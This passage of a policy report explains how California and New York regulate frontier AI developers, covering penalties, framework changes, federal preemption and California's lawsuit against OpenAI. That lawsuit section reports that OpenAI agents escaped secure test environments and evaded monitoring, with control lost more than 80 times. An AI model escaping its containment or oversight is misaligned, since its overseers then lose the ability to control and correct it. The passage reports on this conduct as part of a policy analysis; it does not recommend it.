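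Governor Newsom followed with an executive order on 18 September. He gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend how California could require outside safety evaluators, independent verification of companies' frameworks and a "kill switch" for emergencies (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also asked how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Several of these ideas had been in SB 1047, which he vetoed. The proposals under consideration included placing independent evaluators inside frontier companies (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

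Newsom had also recently signed two bills that prepare for this kind of oversight. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations, which will assess AI systems for safety and risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the organizations. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

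Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) notes that neither law requires a company to use an outside evaluator. A 2025 version of AB 1405 imposed duties for conducting an audit only when another state statute required one, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. SB 53 requires no audits, so it would not have triggered those duties.

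Certification will not by itself make evaluators independent. METR investigated the breach using about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. This doesn't show that the findings were biased, and they were unflattering to OpenAI. But an evaluator that relies on a company for access and computing power may find it hard to insist on questions the company would rather avoid.

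The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It recommends wider incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown orders, and verified company protocols for containing risks and shutting models down. It also proposes a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. All of these need legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, and that Newsom has asked Congress and President Trump to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum.

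The federal government has meanwhile begun to ask developers for incident reports. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, according to Hoefer, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. With no comprehensive federal AI law, it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the demand.

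The table compares the main proposals with the 2023 pledges.

| Proposal | Closest promise in 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Report loss-of-control incidents and near misses | Pledge 2: share information on emerging risks with governments | Restores the broad subject and adds a duty to report |
| Share lessons from investigations with other developers | Pledge 2: share information between companies | Restores it |
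| Independent testing at every stage | Pledge 1: outside red-teaming of major public releases | Restores it and extends it to training and development |
| Stronger cybersecurity throughout development | Pledge 3: protect unreleased weights | Goes further, because it is not limited to weights |
| Monitoring during training and evaluation | None | Goes further |
| Pacing agreement between companies | Pledge 2: develop shared standards | Goes further, with limits on pace and outside verification |
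| Emergency shutdown and limits on self-improvement | None | Goes further |

SB 813 and AB 1405 prepare for the kind of outside testing promised in pledge 1, but they do not restore that promise because companies can still decline to be tested.

A small amendment removing the words about death and bodily injury from the loss-of-control category would probably require a developer in OpenAI's position to report a case like the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena would go further, because "loss of control" is hard to define and a company could dispute whether it had ever fully lost control. They would keep loss of control and deception as sufficient reasons to report, but not necessary ones. A developer would also have to report a serious failure of its safety measures, even if no one could prove what the model was trying to do.

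## What holds companies to their word

When companies made the 2023 pledges, no one was responsible for checking whether they kept them, and there was no set penalty for breaking one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let officials investigate and sue, but the maximum penalties are small compared with the revenue of the largest developers.

### The record under the pledges

The most detailed study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all sixteen signers on 30 yes-or-no questions about the eight pledges, each based on a phrase from the White House text. For pledge 3, for example, one question was whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if the team found enough evidence in what it had published by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored every company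 on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs of scores, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple lowest, with 4, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The table gives the average scores for the four pledges on subjects the state laws also cover.

| Pledge | Average score | Details |
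|---|---|---|
| 1: red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they tested for every risk the pledge lists |
| 2: sharing information | 53% | All sixteen had joined a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| 3: protecting weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |
| 6: public reports | 64% | All sixteen reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations |

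Pledge 3, on weight security, has two averages because the study is inconsistent about Palantir, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the charts. The sixteen companies earned 8 of 48 possible points (17 percent) if Palantir scored zero, and 11 (23 percent) if it received full marks. Either way, the pledge had the lowest score of the eight.

A company could score low without having broken a pledge. Only pledge 6 committed the companies to publish anything, so a company could have run an excellent insider-threat program without mentioning it. The team also scored each company's flagship model, which may not have been in scope. According to Wang and colleagues, the White House changed the scope for the eight companies that signed in September 2023, so that their pledges applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model rather than the industry's best.

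The study also can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten signers, but the members may have been doing more of this work anyway.

Without an official judge, companies could also assess their own compliance. Meta said that it had met the pledge on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. They also disagreed with Salesforce's claim about its bug bounty program because Salesforce did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

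"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" recommends that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public verify compliance. The state laws do best at suiting requirements to companies, since a company that trains no frontier models doesn't have to describe how it protects the weights of such models. Public verification is still difficult because a framework describes a developer's plans but doesn't show whether the developer followed them.

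### After a broken pledge

The main penalty for breaking a pledge was bad publicity, which required someone to notice. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House pledges from its website. After press coverage, Anthropic said it remained committed to them. Publicity worked quickly in that case because anyone could see that the page was gone, but an outsider could not have seen a company cancel its insider-threat program.

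A broken pledge might also support a claim of deception. Federal law and most states' consumer laws prohibit businesses from misleading customers about things that matter to them. If a company advertised that independent experts had red-teamed its new model when none had, a regulator could compare the claim with the company's records. The case would be fairly strong if customers had relied on the claim.

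Most of the pledges would make weaker cases because they are vague promises about the future. If a company promised to "invest" in cybersecurity and later spent too little, a regulator would have to show that the promise misled people when the company made it, for instance because managers never intended to keep it. The company could reply that it had invested something. A company may also break a pledge it never advertised to customers.

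### What a violation can cost

The state laws remove the need to prove that anyone relied on a promise. According to the AGORA copy of SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty for any of four failures:

- not publishing or sending the state a required document;
- making a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits;
- not reporting a critical safety incident;
- not complying with its own frontier AI framework.

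The New York State Senate text lists the same four. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states the amount depends on severity, and the attorney general must sue to collect it. New York's act specifies that it gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation.

Suppose a developer publishes a transparency report two months late, skips a test it promised in its framework, and then tells the public it ran the test.

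| Violation | Most it could pay in California | Most it could pay in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Late transparency report | $1 million | $1 million |
| Skipped test | $1 million | $3 million |
| False claim to have run the test | $1 million | $3 million |
| Total | $3 million | $7 million |

New York's total could be lower if the attorney general sued over all three violations at once. The act doesn't settle whether a violation can be "subsequent" before a court has ruled on an earlier one. The developer might argue that it can't, which would reduce the maximum to $3 million.

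A developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold would lose 0.6 percent of a year's revenue in California and 1.4 percent in New York. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, New York's $7 million is about 74 minutes of revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same $50 billion developer could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

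A company that expected to earn more than $7 million by releasing a model a few weeks early could therefore treat the penalty as a cost of doing business. But neither statute defines what counts as one violation. If a developer promised twenty tests in its framework and skipped them all, the attorney general could count one violation or twenty. Counting twenty would raise the maximum penalty to $20 million in California and $58 million in New York. A lawsuit could also force the company to hand over internal records, and the company might lose customers if a court found that it had lied about safety.

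Smaller frontier developers have duties under both laws, but the penalty clauses name only large frontier developers. Legislators may have wanted to give startups clear duties without the threat of a million-dollar fine. Still, a startup can train a dangerous model, and the penalty clauses give it no reason to report an incident it would rather hide.

California's Unfair Competition Law may partly fill this gap. It prohibits unlawful business practices, so the state can sometimes use it to enforce a statute that has no suitable penalty of its own. A court can order the company to stop and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. A small developer could object that the legislature deliberately exempted it from SB 53's penalties, but the act also provides that its duties do not limit remedies under existing law.

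### New York's office and its powers

New York has a regulator that can act before anything goes wrong. The DFS office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the office opened an online portal on 10 November for large frontier developers, which must register by 1 January 2027.

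To register, a developer files a disclosure statement with its names, its addresses, three people officials can contact, and its owners. A private company must list everyone who has owned at least 5 percent of it in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of 50 percent or more, so many will have nobody to list. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially or the model changes owners.

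Large developers also share the cost of running DIGIT. If the office cost $6 million a year and six developers paid equally, each would owe $1 million, as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation. The act calls for "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether to divide the cost equally, by revenue or in some other way. With these payments, the office doesn't have to rely entirely on New York's general budget, but its funding also depends on how many companies register.

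A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current statement and paid its share. This requirement resembles a licence, except that DIGIT cannot reject a complete statement on the grounds that the developer's model is dangerous. After giving notice and holding a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information, which would come to $365,000 for a full year without a statement. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the office enforces certain provisions itself, whereas the attorney general must go to court for the larger penalties.

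The office's most important power may be to write rules. It could use them to define what a detailed framework contains or to ask for more information about incidents. The act lets the office adopt rules "as needed" but sets no deadline, so companies' duties can begin in January even if the office has written none.

The authority of New York's AI oversight office to require more than information is doubtful. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The only additional requirements the rulemaking clause mentions are for reporting and publication, so requiring a kill switch would probably need a new statute. The same article reports that the office had just made its first full-time hire, a little over three months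 before the law takes effect.

Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit, ASSET, on 17 November. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) says its work includes digital scams, privacy, the duties of AI developers and, from June 2027, protections for children who use chatbots. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) adds that the unit will help develop policy. Frontier developers will thus have specialists watching them, but the unit will also handle many other cases.

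### Following a framework, or changing it

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. In an early accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law's requirement to follow its own framework by releasing the model without the safeguards required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions.

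OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own over long periods, and that its tests had not shown that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

That ambiguity would make a penalty difficult to win. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that OpenAI's reading was wrong, that the Preparedness Framework counted as its frontier AI framework under SB 53, and that the model had passed the computing threshold. Even so, the dispute was more concrete than most arguments over the pledges, because critics could compare a specific release with a written requirement.

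A large frontier developer can also remove a requirement from its own framework. Both laws let it change the framework without the state's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

Suppose a framework promises that outside biologists will test every frontier model before release. On 1 March the developer changes "will test" to "will test where practicable". It releases a model without outside tests on 3 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March. The developer has met the 30-day deadline, although its website still displayed the old promise for four weeks after the release.

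The attorney general would have some arguments against this maneuver. Both laws require a developer to publish a framework and comply with it, so the old promise arguably remained binding until the developer published the new version. The transparency report, due by 3 March, must summarize how far third-party evaluators were involved. If the developer claimed in the report that it had followed its framework but did not mention the change, the report could be misleading. The framework must also describe how the developer updates it. If the developer promised there to hold a board vote or give public notice before any change, skipping that step would itself be a violation.

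Changing a framework can't excuse a violation that has already happened, but a company can change it before doing something it prohibits. A company can also write exceptions into the original text. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A developer that used such a clause might not need to change its framework.

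Anthropic made a more sweeping change to its voluntary policy in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic said that if one developer paused while less careful rivals continued, the world could become less safe.

SB 53 probably did not apply to that decision, because Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic published the change and its reasons anyway. If the promise to pause had been in that framework, the law would have required Anthropic to publish both within 30 days, but not to keep the promise.

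The pledges were harder to weaken in one respect, because the White House published them as a common text. A signer could ignore or renounce a pledge but could not edit it. Under the state laws, a developer writes its own framework and can weaken the wording a little each year. The laws ensure that readers can see each material change and the company's explanation, which is useful if customers, journalists or legislators object. But a company willing to accept the criticism can drop a promise from its framework whenever it wants.

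### California's case against OpenAI

In California's biggest enforcement action so far, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers the community at large. The caption does not cite SB 53.

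The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 penalizes similar conduct. The state did not name SB 53 as a ground for suing, but the statute could still play a supporting part in the case because the Unfair Competition Law can cover violations of other statutes.

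The older laws offer stronger remedies. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation but does not provide for a court order requiring a developer to change its testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order such changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he challenges. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are only $2,500 each, but 400 violations would equal the maximum for one violation of SB 53, and a company with millions of users could face far more.

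The state also avoids some difficult arguments by using these laws. It does not have to prove that the breach was a critical safety incident, which Cal OES had said it was not, or that an internal policy OpenAI broke was part of its frontier AI framework. But it must prove that OpenAI's assurances were misleading or that its testing created a public nuisance. Nuisance law has rarely, if ever, been used to control how a company tests software.

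OpenAI rejects the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. According to the California Attorney General, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. This suggests that the state's general investigative powers produced information that SB 53's reports had not, though less than the state wanted.

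The suit is also the closest thing so far to a test of whether courts will hold companies to voluntary safety promises. If California wins on its deception claim, companies will have a reason to keep promises that no AI statute requires, but also a reason to make fewer of them.

### The federal challenge to state laws

All of these state powers could shrink if the federal government overrides them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The firm considered California's and New York's laws possible prime targets.

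An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the Justice Department can ask a court to strike the law down, for example by arguing that it burdens trade between states too heavily. Congress can preempt state laws, which means replacing them or blocking their enforcement. An agency can preempt them by regulation only if Congress has given it the authority.

In its National Policy Framework for AI, published in spring 2026, the administration asked Congress to preempt state laws, including those on "AI development", according to DWT. That phrase could easily include SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate developers directly. General consumer protection laws would be less likely to be preempted, because they apply to every kind of business. Bonta's case against OpenAI might therefore survive a federal law that preempted SB 53.

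Earlier attempts in Congress to block state AI regulation had failed. The Senate removed a ban on it from the 2025 budget bill. Supporters then tried to put a similar provision into the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* describes a letter against the defense bill provision from a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general. Bonta also opposed an inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcast services, into whether it could preempt state AI laws.

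By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general AI law to replace the state ones. SB 53 remains in force, and New York is registering developers. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted" by federal law, so if Congress overrode only the reporting duty, for example, California could still enforce the duty to follow a framework.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, an exception that requires no action by Congress. If the Defense Department bought a special version of a model under a contract that prohibited any public description of it, the developer could leave that version out of its transparency reports. New York's act has no equivalent clause.

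The administration has relied on voluntary measures rather than binding rules. One example is the set of incident-handling practices that federal agencies published in autumn 2026. Because no statute backs these measures, they have much the same weakness as the 2023 pledges. A company that depends on federal contracts may feel strong pressure to cooperate, but the public has no fixed list of duties to judge it by.

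### Whether the pledges still apply

The pledges "were not undone" when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, as Wang and colleagues note. The companies had made them separately from the order. Under the pledges' terms, the companies intend them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

A signer could argue that its commitments ended on 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The clause doesn't require the regulations to be federal, and SB 53 covers testing, weights, public reports and incidents. A company that had to comply with a detailed statute might reasonably treat it as replacing its informal promises on the same subjects.

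The wording of the clause favors the opposite view. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no duties that match four of the eight pledges, including those on bias research and rewards for people who find flaws. Other laws cover some of these subjects. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, deals with labels for AI-generated images and sound. On the four pledges they do address, SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out major parts of what the companies promised, such as reporting bias and sharing information with each other.

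The argument for expiry is weakest for signers that the frontier laws don't cover. If Salesforce has never trained a model above the computing threshold, SB 53 regulates none of its models, so the law can hardly have replaced Salesforce's promises about them. The same is true of a large developer's models below the threshold.

The clause could also be read as applying to each commitment separately, so that a statute ends only the commitments it replaces. A developer covered by SB 53 might then say that its framework had replaced its commitment to protect unreleased weights, but that its commitment to report on bias still applied. This reading is a sensible compromise, but the text refers to the commitments together and has no procedure for ending just one.

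No court is likely to settle the question directly, because the pledges are statements of intent, not contracts. The question could matter indirectly if a company still advertises the pledges on its website and a regulator accuses it of deception. It would matter more if Congress preempted the state laws without replacing their duties. A company that had treated its pledges as finished in January 2026 would then have no state duties to meet and would not consider itself bound by the pledges.
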